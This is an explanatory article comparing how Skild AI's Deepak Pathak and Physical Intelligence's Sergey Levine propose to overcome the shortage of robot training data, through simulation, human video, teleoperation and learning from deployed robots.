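# Deepak Pathak on the robotics data bottleneck and how to scale past it

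## Why Pathak says robots lack the data that language models had

Deepak Pathak is a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon and the chief executive of Skild AI, a Pittsburgh company he founded in 2023 with a fellow professor, Abhinav Gupta. Skild sells software for controlling robots but doesn't make the robots themselves. Its product is a single model meant to run on any machine, from a factory arm to a four-legged walker. Pathak argues that robotics mainly lacks data, and that the usual way of collecting it, having people steer robots by hand, can't supply enough. He has a large financial stake in this view. Skild raised $1.4 billion in January 2026 at a valuation of $14 billion, and by September it had revenue running at $100 million a year and robots at more than 60 companies, according to Popa (2026), in *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue selling robots a brain*. Skild also has a commercial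 interest in the conclusion that no single kind of data is enough, because its selling point is one model trained on every kind.

### What a robot has to learn

A language model learns to continue text. A robot policy, the trained model that turns what a robot senses into movements, has to produce the angle of each joint and the torque of each motor, which web pages do not contain. It must keep revising them as the sensors register the effect of the last movement. Skild AI's *Building the general-purpose robotic brain* (2025) describes a model with two parts. The slower part chooses the action, and the faster part converts that choice into joint angles and torques.

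Pathak says the difficulty lies in contact. Gordon (2025) reports in *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* that at a conference in December 2025, Pathak showed a Skild robot skipping down a sidewalk and pointed out that it was touching only the ground. Someone who picks up a bottle or climbs stairs uses vision to "continuously correct" the movement. Text leaves all of this out because even people who make tea every morning don't know how much torque they apply to the kettle.

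Pathak sometimes goes further, arguing in TheWrap's *This Professor Has a Path Toward Human-Level AI. It Isn't LLMs* that a language model could train on every physics textbook on earth and still be unable to visualise a ball dropping from a hand. His argument that robots lack data does not depend on this claim, because a language model's training text contains no motor commands, and a robot cannot move without them.

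### Four kinds of training data

Robot training data comes in trajectories, also called episodes. Each one records the sensor readings and movements at every moment of one attempt at a task. When Skild released its S1 model in August 2026, Pathak gave Wessling a list of four sources of training data (*Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model*, 2026).

In teleoperation, a person steers a robot by remote control while the machine records every motor command in the form the policy will later need. A handheld gripper with sensors (often called UMI) or a sensor glove requires no robot, because the person does the task directly and the device records the hand's motion. This data is slightly cheaper to collect than teleoperation data, but slightly further from the form a robot can use.

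Human video is the most plentiful source. It includes egocentric video, filmed from the viewpoint of the person doing the task, and the millions of instructional clips on YouTube. But video doesn't show forces, torques or touch, as Skild AI's *Learning by watching human videos* (2026) acknowledges. The human body also differs from the robot's, a mismatch roboticists call the embodiment gap. The last source is simulation, where a virtual robot practises and the software can measure every force. In the NVIDIA AI Podcast's *One Brain, Any Robot* (2026), a speaker who seems to be Gupta said simulation could produce trillions of examples a day. But a simulator's physics and images differ from those of the real world, a problem known as the sim-to-real gap.

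The company rated the four in Skild AI's *Introducing S1*, where "hardware proximity" means how closely the data resembles the robot that will do the work:

| Source | Hardware proximity | Diversity | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | High | Low | Low |
| Handheld gripper (UMI) | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Egocentric video | Low | High | High |
| Simulation | Moderate | Low | High |

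These are the company's judgements, unsupported by measurements, and its founders disagree on one entry. Wessling reports that Pathak described simulation as very diverse, but the table rates its diversity low, and on the podcast Gupta also called it scalable "but not diverse". Perhaps they mean different things. A simulator can vary the lighting and friction endlessly, but somebody has to build each new kitchen. If the table is right, the only highly diverse source is video of people, which is also the source furthest from the robot. Pathak concludes that there is "no golden path" and that a developer has to combine all four sources.

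### No internet of robot data

Language models could start from text that people had already written and put online. "There is no internet of robot data," Pathak said on the NVIDIA AI Podcast, and he concluded that developers can't be choosy about what goes into the model. Gupta gives the same reason for building one model for all machines, arguing in The Next Web's *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here* (2026) that any one task or type of robot yields too little data on its own.

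Both men had worked around the shortage for years before they founded the company. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Skild*, an investor's friendly account, describes them trying online video, teleoperation, real-world collection and simulation in turn. In an early real-world collection project, published in 2016, Lerrel Pinto and Gupta had a robot teach itself to grasp objects over 50,000 tries, which took 700 hours of robot time, or about 50 seconds a try.

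In January 2026, Skild AI objected to teleoperation, the obvious way to make the missing data, on grounds of diversity and scale. Pathak repeated both objections in August but granted that the data is very high quality.

The diversity objection is that teleoperation can happen only where there is already a robot, usually in a laboratory, so the recordings miss the mess and variety of ordinary places. This may be a fair account of common practice, but robots can be teleoperated elsewhere. Physical Intelligence, a competitor of Skild's, teleoperated its robots in a range of settings. Its co-founder Sergey Levine, also a Berkeley professor, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* that its robots can now go into an unfamiliar home and try to clean the kitchen. Skild's own plans depend on the objection weakening over time, since it counts on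 deployed robots to send back data from more and more kinds of workplace.

The objection about scale is harder to answer. Teleoperation runs in real time, so collecting an hour of data occupies a person and a robot for an hour. Skild AI argued that even a global workforce operating robots around the clock could not, in any feasible time, match the trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train a language model. But many robots can collect data at once, so the strength of the objection depends on how many robots there are and how much data a general-purpose policy needs. The argument is weakest on how much data is needed.

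### How much would be enough

In July 2025 Skild AI said that trillions of examples were needed, more than real-world collection could deliver in the near future. In a footnote, the company gave a "back-of-envelope" estimate that collecting 100 trillion trajectories would take years even if everyone on earth collected data.

If 8 billion people split 100 trillion trajectories equally, each person would have to contribute 12,500. That would take about 3.4 years at ten a day, or 25 days at 500 a day.

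Which of these is realistic depends on how long an episode lasts and how many hours people work. If an episode lasts 50 seconds, like the grasps of 2016, 500 of them take about seven hours. If it lasts ten minutes, like the longest tasks Skild has shown with S1, everyone would reach 12,500 episodes in about ten months by working one seven-hour shift a day. So the work would take "years", as the footnote says, only if people did it part-time.

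But the footnote also leaves out the robots. Eight billion people teleoperating at once would need eight billion robots. A million robots running nonstop, at 50 seconds an episode, would need about 160 years to record 100 trillion trajectories. For teleoperation, this makes the case for Skild's conclusion much stronger than its own calculation did. Gloves and cameras need no robot, so the 25-day estimate still holds for them, at least on paper.

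Skild AI did not explain how it arrived at a need for trillions of trajectories, saying only that a decade of research had made the need "crystal clear". The figure in its post also varies, from trillions in the body to a hundred trillion in the footnote. A target of one trillion would require 125 trajectories from each person on Earth, which would take less than two weeks at ten a day. By January 2026 the measure had become the tokens of a language model. A trillion tokens is a very different target from a trillion trajectories, because a token is a fragment of text, whereas a trajectory is a whole task with hundreds or thousands of moments in it.

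No one has a reliable way to convert between amounts of robot data and amounts of text. Levine told Patel that a recording of robot experience takes up an enormous number of bytes but probably carries comparatively little information, because successive moments are so alike. Asked whether his aims would require 100 or 1,000 times more data, he said that nobody knows, though it was reasonable to guess that robots need as much experience as language models did. Skild's own practice seems at odds with its target. The largest training set in its controlled study of S1 held 100,000 hours, which would be about seven million trajectories at 50 seconds an episode.

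### The 100,000-year gap

A better-known estimate comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, an editorial published in *Science Robotics* on 27 August 2025. Citing a social media post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, Goldberg (2025) estimated that a person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model, which is a language model that also takes in pictures. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of recordings and had taken a little under a year to collect. At that pace, collecting a robot dataset the size of ChatGPT's would take 100,000 years.

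Goldberg at least shows his calculation, so its assumptions are visible. He supposes that a robot needs as many hours of experience as a person would need to read a language model's training data, which no evidence establishes. He also holds the pace of collection fixed, more to dramatise the gap than to forecast, but the pace has changed. Pathak told Wessling in August 2026 that Skild had "millions of hours" of data, and one million hours is about 114 years. Skild mixes data from different sources, so its total is not directly comparable with Goldberg's one year of robot recordings, but it does suggest how quickly the total can grow once a company no longer requires all its data to come from robots.

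The published figures differ by orders of magnitude. Levine estimated that Physical Intelligence's data was 10 to 100 times smaller than the datasets used to train models on images and text together. Goldberg's factor is 100,000. Skild's 100 trillion trajectories, at 50 seconds each, would last 160 million years, about 1,600 times Goldberg's total. The figures differ partly because Levine counted his own company's data, while Goldberg counted the largest publicly reported dataset. All three support the claim that robot data is scarce, but they don't show how much data a developer should collect or that real-world data will never be enough.

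Goldberg also doubts that simulation and online video, the two large substitutes Pathak relies on, can make up for the shortage, at least for handling objects. Simulators get friction and small deformations slightly wrong, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but he does not expect anyone to solve the problem of recovering exact finger movements from flat images in the foreseeable future. He would instead put robots into paying work now and have them collect data as they work. To make them reliable enough, he would combine learned models with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, meaning separate modules for tasks such as motion planning, built on geometry and physics, that engineers can test and repair one at a time. His example is Ambi Robotics, whose package-sorting machines gathered 22 years of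 robot data over four years. Goldberg co-founded Ambi, so he too is recommending what his company sells.

### Why a language model does not fill the gap

Robot data is scarce and web data is plentiful, so many developers start with a vision-language model trained on web data. They train it further on robot trajectories until it outputs movements, which makes it a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Skild AI attacked this practice in July 2025, writing that competitors take an existing vision-language model, "sprinkle in" less than 1% of real robot data and call the result a robotics foundation model. It compared such models to a Potemkin village, a row of fake house fronts, because they contain a great deal of information about what things are called and none about how to act on them. Skild says this is why their demonstrations tend to show a robot picking up an unfamiliar object and putting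 it somewhere else, a task that tests recognition more than physical skill.

The 1% is a weaker point than it looks, because a small share of a huge total can still be large. By Goldberg's count, one percent of a vision-language model's training data would be a thousand years of robot recordings, far more than anyone had reported. The robot data is sufficient if a model can learn movement from it after learning the rest from web data.

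Levine thinks the web data is useful, though he was not answering Skild when he said so to Patel. His company builds the kind of model Skild was criticising, which combines Gemma, an open Google model, with a component that generates the movements. He said the pre-trained model supplies prior knowledge. It can identify objects and tell roughly where they are in an image. It can also make sensible guesses about events the robot has never experienced, such as what might happen after it walks past a slippery-floor sign. He added that including web data in robot training measurably helps robots cope with new situations. He also described a laundry-folding robot that accidentally picked up two shirts and put the extra one back in the bin. Nobody had planned this behaviour, and the robot repeated it whenever his team reran the test.

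Much of this is compatible with Skild's complaint. Levine calls the borrowed knowledge "a little bit abstracted", and he credits the shirt episode to training on varied behaviour at scale, which supports the case for robot data. But Skild's image of the painted front goes too far. Knowing which object is the mug, and that it might break, is part of picking it up, and a policy that gets this knowledge from the web can use its scarce trajectories to learn the grip. The two companies still disagree about how many trajectories the grip requires, and neither has published a number.

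### Tesla's driving data

Pathak is just as sceptical of the very large store of driving data that Tesla has collected over the years, even though it comes from machines in the physical world. In an interview at Davos in January 2026, he argued that this data will not help Optimus, the humanoid robot Tesla is building, to generalise (Heath, 2026, *Building one AI brain for every robot*). His reason is probably that driving well involves no contact with anything but the road, though this is an inference from what he had said a month earlier about the skipping robot. A household robot has to touch things all day, and footage of traffic contains no examples of a hand closing on a cup.

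Goldberg admires how Waymo's robot taxis improve from their own recordings, but claims only that they learn related skills, such as merging on a highway. Tesla now points to a different source of data for Optimus: the workers in its factories. According to PYMNTS's *Tesla Says Optimus Is the First Robot That Learns by Watching*, the Tesla executive Ashok Elluswamy compared the robot to the company's driver-assistance software on its July 2026 earnings call because both can draw on a "broad fleet of humans".

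## How simulation, human video and many robot bodies are meant to supply the data

Pathak wants most of a robot's training to come from simulators and videos of people, which don't require a robot to be present. Each leaves out something that teleoperation captures, so his plan combines them and builds one model that can learn from any body.

### Practice in simulation

A policy in a simulator learns by trial and error, a method known as reinforcement learning. The virtual robot tries a movement, the software scores the result, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring movements more likely. Falls don't damage any hardware, and thousands of copies can practise at once. To bridge the sim-to-real gap, engineers usually change friction, weight and motor strength from one virtual world to the next, so that the policy can't depend on any one setting. If they vary these widely enough, the policy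 should also work in the real world.

*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) also varied the robot's body. The software generated 100,000 virtual two-legged and four-legged robots, with and without wheels. It varied the joints and their order, the mass and how it was distributed, and how strongly the motors responded. None of the bodies copied a robot on the market. The policy earned points for moving at a commanded speed and staying upright, and lost points for jerky or forceful movement. It never received a description of the body it was controlling.

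LocoFormer had to infer what body it was controlling from how that body responded, which takes time. Earlier walking policies used only the last few hundred milliseconds of history, enough to handle small variations on one known robot. A six-layer version of LocoFormer can use about 18 seconds, or 896 steps at 50 a second, and its memory is kept after a fall. Training counted the total score over several attempts, so an early fall could lead to a higher total if the policy walked better afterwards. While the model adapts to a body, its weights stay fixed and only the contents of its memory change. This is a form of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a new task from examples without further training.

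Liu and colleagues tested the policy on simulated copies of ten commercial and research robots that it had never controlled, in 1,000 randomised environments for each robot. The score, from 0 to 1, is the average distance covered towards a target.

| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Expert trained on the test robot itself | 0.99 |
| LocoFormer after five seconds of practice | 0.98 |
| LocoFormer with no practice | 0.96 |
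| Policy given the body's layout, with a short memory | 0.78 |
| Older type of network (GRU), trained like LocoFormer | 0.37 |

A long memory helped more than a description of the robot's body. On TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankle joints, a policy given the description scored 0.07. LocoFormer, with its long memory, scored 0.87, and 0.96 after five seconds of practice.

The evidence from real robots consists of demonstrations, without success rates. The researchers locked one knee of a four-legged robot while it was walking. The robot tipped forwards, shifted its weight back, and was walking on three legs within two or three seconds, although no three-legged robot had appeared in training. After they cut off a robot's lower legs, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds (tens of seconds, according to a caption in the same paper) before it began moving by swinging its thighs widely.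 A robot balancing on two legs with no ankle motors fell at first but walked steadily on its third attempt.

This took 500 times the computing of a policy for a single robot, which is little per body when spread over 100,000 bodies. But a walking robot touches only the ground, a limitation Pathak had also pointed out in his own skipping robot. Liu and colleagues expect the recipe to work for other skills wherever a simulator can produce the data. They also concede that people had to design the range of bodies by hand, and that this might be hard to do in general.

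Skild's table rates simulation low on diversity, although Pathak had called it very diverse in his interview with Wessling and, in September 2026, told NVIDIA, a Skild investor, that NVIDIA's software helped create "scalable, diverse experience". LocoFormer helps explain the discrepancy. Its policy trained on an enormous number of bodies, but they were all of four kinds that the researchers had thought of in advance, and they all performed the same task.

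Simulating how robots handle objects also requires better physics. Skild and NVIDIA are still developing software to model how robots touch and grip solid objects, so Goldberg's doubts about simulated contact remain.

### A century of soccer

In September 2026 Skild applied simulation to soccer, which involves more contact than walking. Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026) describes a policy that played against recent versions of itself, so its opponents improved as it did. Rewarded only for scoring, it learned over 140 simulated years to dribble past defenders, shield the ball and tackle. Skild then moved the policy to a real humanoid, which played against a person. Takahashi (2026), in *Skild AI teaches S1 robot to play soccer*, reports early signs of passing in games with four players.

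That is about 140 times as long as the largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of a year earlier, though the robot spent all that time on one game.

Skild used human movements to train its model before self-play, but used no human demonstrations during self-play. According to Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026), the model first practiced kicking, and dribbling at different speeds and in different directions. Each drill had its own reward and a human reference. The policy then combined and adapted these basic skills in simulation. This is closer to Pathak's general plan than having a robot learn soccer from nothing would have been.

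How much the S1 model contributed is unclear. Google DeepMind had already published work in 2024 in which miniature humanoids learned one-on-one soccer in simulation and then played on real hardware. Skild has not disclosed how much computing the training took or how many matches ran in parallel, and it has promised details of the transfer to hardware later. The company does not claim that its soccer player surpasses humans, but it hopes self-play will let robots surpass the people they learn from, because models pre-trained on human data are "capped at human capability".

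### What a robot can take from a video

*Human-to-Robot Imitation in the Wild* (Bahl, Gupta and Pathak, 2022) presented WHIRL, a method that starts from a video of a person doing a household task. Vision software finds the hand in each frame, estimates how the wrist is turned and detects when the hand touches something. WHIRL reduces this to the points where contact begins, where the hand goes next and where contact ends. It then uses a depth camera to convert these points into positions that the robot's gripper can move to.

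Copying those positions often failed because the robot's gripper differs from a human hand and the software makes errors in locating things. WHIRL therefore treats the person's path as a first guess. The robot tries variations on it and films each one. Software then erases the person from the original video and the robot from the new ones, so that it can compare what happened to the drawer regardless of who opened it. The robot keeps its ten best attempts and starts the next round from those.

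With the copied path alone, the robot succeeded about 43% of the time on drawers and about 40% on doors. After two rounds of practice, it succeeded 83% of the time on drawers and 92% on doors. Without the erasing step, it reached only 47% on drawers and 53% on doors. Bahl and colleagues used the full method to train robots on 20 tasks, in a few hours each. Placing objects on shelves went less well, because an error of a couple of centimetres could leave the arm stuck.

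A year later, Bahl, Mendonca and colleagues (2023), in *Affordances from Human Videos as a Versatile Representation for Robotics*, copied even less from the person. A robot can plan its own way to a door handle, so their model predicts only where to make contact and which way to move afterwards. They trained it on images taken before the person's hand appeared, since a robot will face a scene with no hand in it. Real robots used the predictions to gather 30 to 150 attempts at each of eight tasks, then learned from those attempts. They succeeded 57% of the time on average, against 25% for the best earlier method. They opened a door at least 90% of the time but succeeded at a task with a knife at most 30% of the time.

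Both projects got around the embodiment gap by keeping only what a person and a robot have in common. Neither recovered how hard the person pushed, and the 2023 paper left force and touch to future work.

S1 uses video more directly. Skild AI pre-trained it on recordings in which only a demonstration specified the task, sometimes one from a different scene or body. To predict the right movements, the model had to infer the demonstrator's goal. In one example, the video showed someone watering a plant with a watering can. The robot had only a cup of water, so it used the cup to water the plant.

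### Why watching is not enough

On the NVIDIA AI Podcast, Gupta credited Pathak with the observation that if people could learn everything from video, anyone who watched Roger Federer would soon play like him. Gupta used the example again with The Next Web to explain what simulation adds. A player who has seen the stroke still has to practise it in a high wind or with a wet ball, and learn to recover when something goes wrong.

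The WHIRL results support the first half of this, since practice roughly doubled what copying alone achieved. But WHIRL's robot practised on real drawers, and Federer practised on real courts. The Federer example is therefore a good argument for practice, but weak evidence on whether simulated practice is enough. LocoFormer suggests that it largely is for walking, while Goldberg disputes that it is for picking things up.

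### People as another kind of robot

In July 2025 Skild AI wrote that it trains on many kinds of body, including people, "since humans are also a form of robot". A model that already controls arms, quadrupeds and humanoids can treat a person in a video as one more body, which a model built for a single machine can't easily do. Training on many bodies also pushes the model to learn what carries over between them, such as which way a drawer opens. The usable data then includes recordings of every machine, not just one, plus everything people have filmed themselves doing.

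Gupta's second argument, which he made on the podcast, is that a corner case in one line of work is the central case in another. For example, a package is a rare obstacle for a floor-cleaning robot, but handling packages is a sorting robot's whole job, and a shared model can learn from both.

LocoFormer shows that a single policy can control many robots. Its list of joints is long enough for most legged machines, and each robot uses only the entries for the joints it has. Human video is harder to use this way because it contains no motor commands, whereas the simulator recorded every command that LocoFormer's virtual robots received. LocoFormer doesn't show that a model can infer the missing commands, which are the most important part of the data.

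Skild had also not shown all of this in one model by August 2026. Pathak told Wessling that the results showing a humanoid adapting to a broken limb came from an earlier version, and that the company had not had time to scale S1 to humanoids. The soccer player three weeks later was a humanoid, but it used its feet rather than its hands.

### Video, then simulation, then a little real data

Gupta explained on the podcast in April 2026 how Skild combines these sources of data. Skild first trains its model on video, which teaches it what tasks look like in many different places. It then trains the model in simulation, which makes it robust, and finally on a small amount of data from the real robot and the real job, which makes it precise. The founders compared this to language models, which learn from a great deal of mixed-quality text before a company such as Amazon adapts one with a small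 amount of its own. To prepare a robot to assemble computer hardware, they said, Skild might collect data on that robot for a few days, or simulate the job if it already had digital models of the parts.

The published figures for how much real data this takes are hard to reconcile. In January 2026, Skild AI said a new skill takes under an hour of data, but gave no success rate. NVIDIA's *Robotics and Edge AI* reports that Skild reached 60% to 80% task performance within hours of data collection. In August, while arguing for S1, Skild AI wrote that robust policies for even moderately complex tasks need tens to hundreds of hours of post-training data.

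They probably describe different standards. A robot that succeeds 70% of the time has learned the task, but no factory could use it. Skild AI's *The Hidden Pillar of Robotics*, published in September 2026, reports that the company's model took a week to cook its first egg and another two months to do it reliably with different eggs and setups. It also reports that the last 5% of performance takes far more effort than the first 95%. If that is typical, "a little real data" may be enough to get a robot started, but getting it ready for work will probably take more.

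### From factories to homes

Skild expects its deployed robots to supply more of this data over time. Robots in factories would send back recordings that improve the shared model, so the next job needs less new data. The founders call this a data flywheel. They plan to start in factories, move to less orderly places such as hospitals, grocery stores and hotels, and reach homes last. Gupta warned The Next Web that it would be slow, because somebody has to install the robots one at a time.

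Skild had hundreds of robots at work by August 2026. A few hundred robots running around the clock would record a few hundred years of experience every year, so the data's repetitiveness is a bigger concern than its quantity. *The Hidden Pillar of Robotics* concedes that thousands more recordings of a robot opening a particular bottle cap may add little if the robot already does it reliably. Skild's answer is to pool what many specialised robots have learned. It compares this to a high-school student who could earn separate doctorates in chemistry, physics and mathematics, then give all that knowledge to their younger self.

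The idea is plausible, and close to Goldberg's own advice to put robots into paying work and learn from the data they record. But neither the podcast nor the post gives any measure of how much factory data reduces the data needed in a hospital or a home. Factories come first because little in them changes, which also makes them the least similar to homes. According to NVIDIA, Skild can use deployment data only where its customers' agreements allow it.

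### How the plan changed

In July 2025 Skild AI pre-trained its model on simulation and internet video, and only then used "targeted real-world data" to fit it to a customer's job. Six months later, real robot data seemed to play an even smaller role, at under an hour per skill. Gupta's recipe in April 2026 kept the same order, as did The Next Web's account on 24 August.

A week after that, in the "no golden path" interview, Pathak described combining human video with glove or teleoperation data in pre-training. *Physical Self-Play* lists video, gloves, simulation and teleoperation under pre-training, followed by reinforcement learning in simulation or on deployed robots. In fourteen months, teleoperation data had moved from the end of the process to the beginning, though Pathak still considers it slow to collect and narrow in range.

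The reason may be that Skild wants S1 to take on a new task from one video with no further training. This removes the later training stage, where real data used to supply the precision, so the pre-training data must already contain all the information S1 needs about real motors and grippers.

Skild AI has also become more selective about its data. In April Pathak said that robotics could not pick and choose its data. By August the company was spending three dollars on quality control for every dollar it spent on collection, because noisy data can make a model worse. Pathak may have been talking about kinds of data and the company about individual recordings. Even so, a year earlier Skild had based its argument mainly on the need for trillions of examples. The case for recordings from real robots, which Pathak himself rates very highly for quality, grows stronger as quality matters more.

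## The rival case for building on real robot experience

Sergey Levine would reverse Gupta's recipe, which starts with video and simulation and ends with a little data from the real robot. Levine wants to start with a large amount of real robot data, then add simulation and human video. He accepts that those sources are useful, but thinks a model can't learn much from them until it has learned from acting in the physical world. His company, Physical Intelligence, sells models built on robot data, so he also has a financial stake in the answer.

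### The pilot and the simulator

In September 2025 Patel asked Levine why robots shouldn't learn in simulators, since pilots and racing drivers learn a great deal that way. Levine answered that a pilot in a simulator is trying to learn to fly a plane. The pilot knows they will have to pass a test and then fly a few hundred passengers, so they pay attention to whatever will matter in the air. A model trained on simulated and real data together has no such aim and just has two things to master. Levine thought the model was more like someone who has played a video game with planes in it and is then put in a real cockpit. The game was of some use, but the player was trying to get good at the game rather than learn to fly.

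He made a similar point about video. Someone who spends a year watching recordings of different sports, and only then learns that they must play tennis, has mostly wasted the year because they didn't know what to look for.

Engineers can partly make up for the model's lack of an aim by varying the simulator's physics, so that the model doesn't benefit from mastering the quirks of one virtual world. LocoFormer could walk with real robots without having to distinguish the real world from the simulated ones, because the robots were close enough to the virtual bodies it had trained on. The pilot comparison therefore overstates the difficulty of learning to walk in simulation. It is more convincing for handling objects, because nobody can yet specify a range of simulated shirts that is sure to include the crumpled one in the basket.

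Patel suggested getting around the problem by rewarding the model for whatever simulated practice improved its performance on the real task. Levine replied that all such schemes depend on being able to train for the real task, and that real data is the only well-understood way to do that. He is probably right, but checking whether practice has helped should take much less real data than learning the whole task.

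### What language models learned first

Developers now train language models on a lot of synthetic text to solve hard problems. Levine told Patel that this works only because the models had already learned from a huge amount of real text. He expects robots to follow the same order, and thinks the way to make simulation useful is to get very good at using real data first.

He explained why in a 2026 interview, The Peterman Post's *Sergey Levine*. Someone who has salted food before can watch a cook reach for the salt shaker and remember the step as "add salt", without working out what each muscle did. A robot with enough experience of its own could do the same with video. Levine admitted that this was "a little bit upside down" compared with the common view that the success of internet text is a reason to start from YouTube.

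The precedent is a stronger argument against simulation than against video. A video of someone salting soup is real data in most respects, because the salt is real and only the body differs from the robot's. According to tbreak, the GEN-1.5 model from Generalist AI, another company building robot models, could follow a demonstration recorded entirely in simulation, although its pre-training had included no simulation data. Levine recommends this order, with real data first and simulation second. But Generalist gets much of its real data from people wearing sensors, which is closer to Pathak's plan than to Levine's.

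### Facts and rehearsal

Levine's broadest objection is that a system can't learn anything new about the world from experience it has made up. He told Patel that it can rehearse and consider what would have happened if it had acted differently, but the information has to come from somewhere. Engineers used to supply it by writing equations into a simulator. Levine thinks a model trained on experience will make a better simulator, because it will have picked up details from the world that no engineer would write down.

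This is hard to dispute as a claim about facts. If a simulator has the wrong friction for wet glass, running it more won't correct the error. But a robot needs skill as well as facts. Someone who has only memorised the rules of chess will lose to anyone who has practised. LocoFormer's simulator contained only physics that engineers already understood, yet none of them could have written LocoFormer's walking policy by hand. So when Levine grants that simulation is good for rehearsal, he concedes most of what Pathak needs wherever the physics is well known. The objection doesn't apply to video, because a recording of a kitchen contains facts about kitchens.

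### When the model can tell the difference

In his essay *Sporks of AGI*, Levine argued that substitute data becomes less useful as models improve. Data from a simulator or a human hand helps a robot only where the model treats it like data from the real robot. A stronger model is better at distinguishing a hand from a gripper and can learn a separate behaviour for each, so less carries over to the robot. Developers can hide the difference by limiting what the model sees, but Levine likened this to lobotomising it, because much of a large model's value lies in picking up on such details. He concluded that substitute data should supplement robot data, not replace it.

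Pathak's early work counts against the last part of this. WHIRL hid the difference between the person and the robot by erasing both from its videos, and did much worse without that step. But it never trained a large policy on the edited videos, so it is a weak test of Levine's claim about large models.

Levine has since told The Peterman Post that as his colleagues trained on more data from more kinds of robot, the model came to represent a person and a robot doing the same task in almost the same way. This supports putting robot data first, but it contradicts his essay's prediction that a better-trained model would represent the two more differently.

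Developers can also label the difference instead of hiding it. Live in the Future reports that prompts for Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model specify the speed, quality and type of control wanted, as well as the task. This lets the model learn from sources that would conflict if they were mixed without labels.

One reader of Levine's essay doubted that the lobotomy effect exists and wanted to see an experiment in which a policy gets worse as the share of synthetic data goes up. Another pointed out that a human hand resembles a robot hand with fingers more than a simple gripper does. If robots are going to have fingers, today's teleoperated gripper recordings are also a substitute, and possibly a worse one than video of people.

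Levine concedes part of this. He told The Peterman Post that a model still generally needs data from the robot it will run on, though less of it if the model has learned from other robots. He also described an arm that folded a T-shirt even though his team had no recordings of that arm folding one. The model generated an image of the arm at the next stage of the fold, then worked out the joint angles from the image. So even robot recordings need to be translated for a different robot, and his company is getting better at doing that.

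### Drills and matches

In the best reply to the essay, a tennis fan commented that the thing itself is obviously the best thing to train on, and that what matters is how much of it a robot needs. The commenter noted that a tennis player can get pretty strong on drills alone before moving on to strong opponents. Levine answered that quite a few people had told him the essay was obvious, and that about half of them thought it was obviously right and half thought it was obviously wrong.

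Skild's soccer policy learned in much this way, from kicking drills to simulated matches to a game against a person. But a tennis drill uses a real court, a real ball and the player's own arm. It leaves out the opponent but keeps the body and the physics, which video and simulation get wrong. The comparison is good evidence that simplified practice can teach most of a skill, but much weaker evidence that practice in somebody else's body can.

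The reader was still asking the right question, and cost doesn't settle it. Wing VC's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics* puts teleoperation at over $100 an hour, so a million hours would cost at least $100 million, about 7% of what Skild raised in January 2026. When Patel asked why Physical Intelligence didn't just hire 100 times as many operators, Levine said, without mentioning the expense, that more of the same data would teach robots more tasks. But he said his team was still working out which data would make robots fast and reliable, and wanted to know before scaling up.

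### Learning from the robot's own attempts

Levine's approach begins with teleoperation, but it would be a mistake to call it "teleoperation-heavy". In *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, a 2026 conference talk, he acknowledged that most robot learning still relies on demonstrations and set out how robots could improve from their own experience instead. He had told Patel that demonstrations come first because trial and error takes far too long for a robot that knows nothing. Once it has the basics, it can learn quickly from practice.

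Copying demonstrations alone rarely makes a robot reliable. Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025) explains that a small error, such as a gripper slightly out of place, puts the robot in a situation a little different from anything in its training. The robot is then more likely to make a bigger error, and the errors compound. Demonstrations don't help much because a skilled operator seldom gets into those situations.

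The company's method, Recap, has the robot attempt the task while an expert stands by to take over when the robot goes wrong. The expert's corrections show the robot how to recover from its own mistakes. For finer improvements, Recap trains a second model, called a value function, to estimate how many steps remain before the task is finished. Recap counts an action as good if it brings the end closer than expected and bad if it pushes the end further away. This helps identify mistakes that cause trouble only later. If a robot picks up an espresso machine's coffee holder at a bad angle, it will struggle only when inserting the holder, but the estimate can get worse as soon as the robot grasps it.

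The policy then trains on all the attempts, with each action labelled good or bad. When the robot is working, the policy is told to produce good actions. It can therefore do better than the average of its training data, which plain copying can't.

When Physical Intelligence included this experience, the robot's success rate at making espresso and the number of drinks it completed per hour both more than doubled. Its success rate rose above 90%. In a chocolate factory, the robot assembled and labelled 59 boxes that the factory used for its products. For the box task, the company collected 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds. With a limit of ten minutes a box, one round would take at most 160 hours of robot time. Skild estimates tens to hundreds of hours for a moderately complex task, so the two companies roughly agree on how many hours it takes to make a robot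 reliable.

The robots were less independent than they appear in the videos. The company's post shows the espresso robot working from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m. Levine told The Peterman Post that it ran for 13 hours and that a person updated its instructions about every five minutes, including when to clean the machine. The robot also got better at the tasks it practised, but Levine is hoping for more. He said a milestone still to come is a robot that goes into a setting it wasn't trained for and keeps improving there until it is reliable enough to be useful.

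There is some evidence that data from working robots improves the underlying model. In February 2026, Physical Intelligence compared two versions of its model on laundry, both fine-tuned for the job. One had also been pre-trained on recordings from Weave, a partner company. That version had 42% fewer runs of missed grasps per load and needed 50% fewer interventions. This is a good result for data that closely matches the job, but it doesn't show that laundry recordings help a robot do anything else, and Levine himself is wary of assuming so. He told The Peterman Post that a car factory's welding robot might record a million welds a month, but the company would be unlikely to get anything from them except a robot that welds cars.

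Practice of this kind weakens Pathak's objection that every hour of data takes an hour of somebody's time. Each hour of data still takes an hour of a robot's time, so the shortage becomes one of robots instead of operators. Skild has reached a similar view, and its plan now allows for practice on deployed robots.

### What the other labs train on

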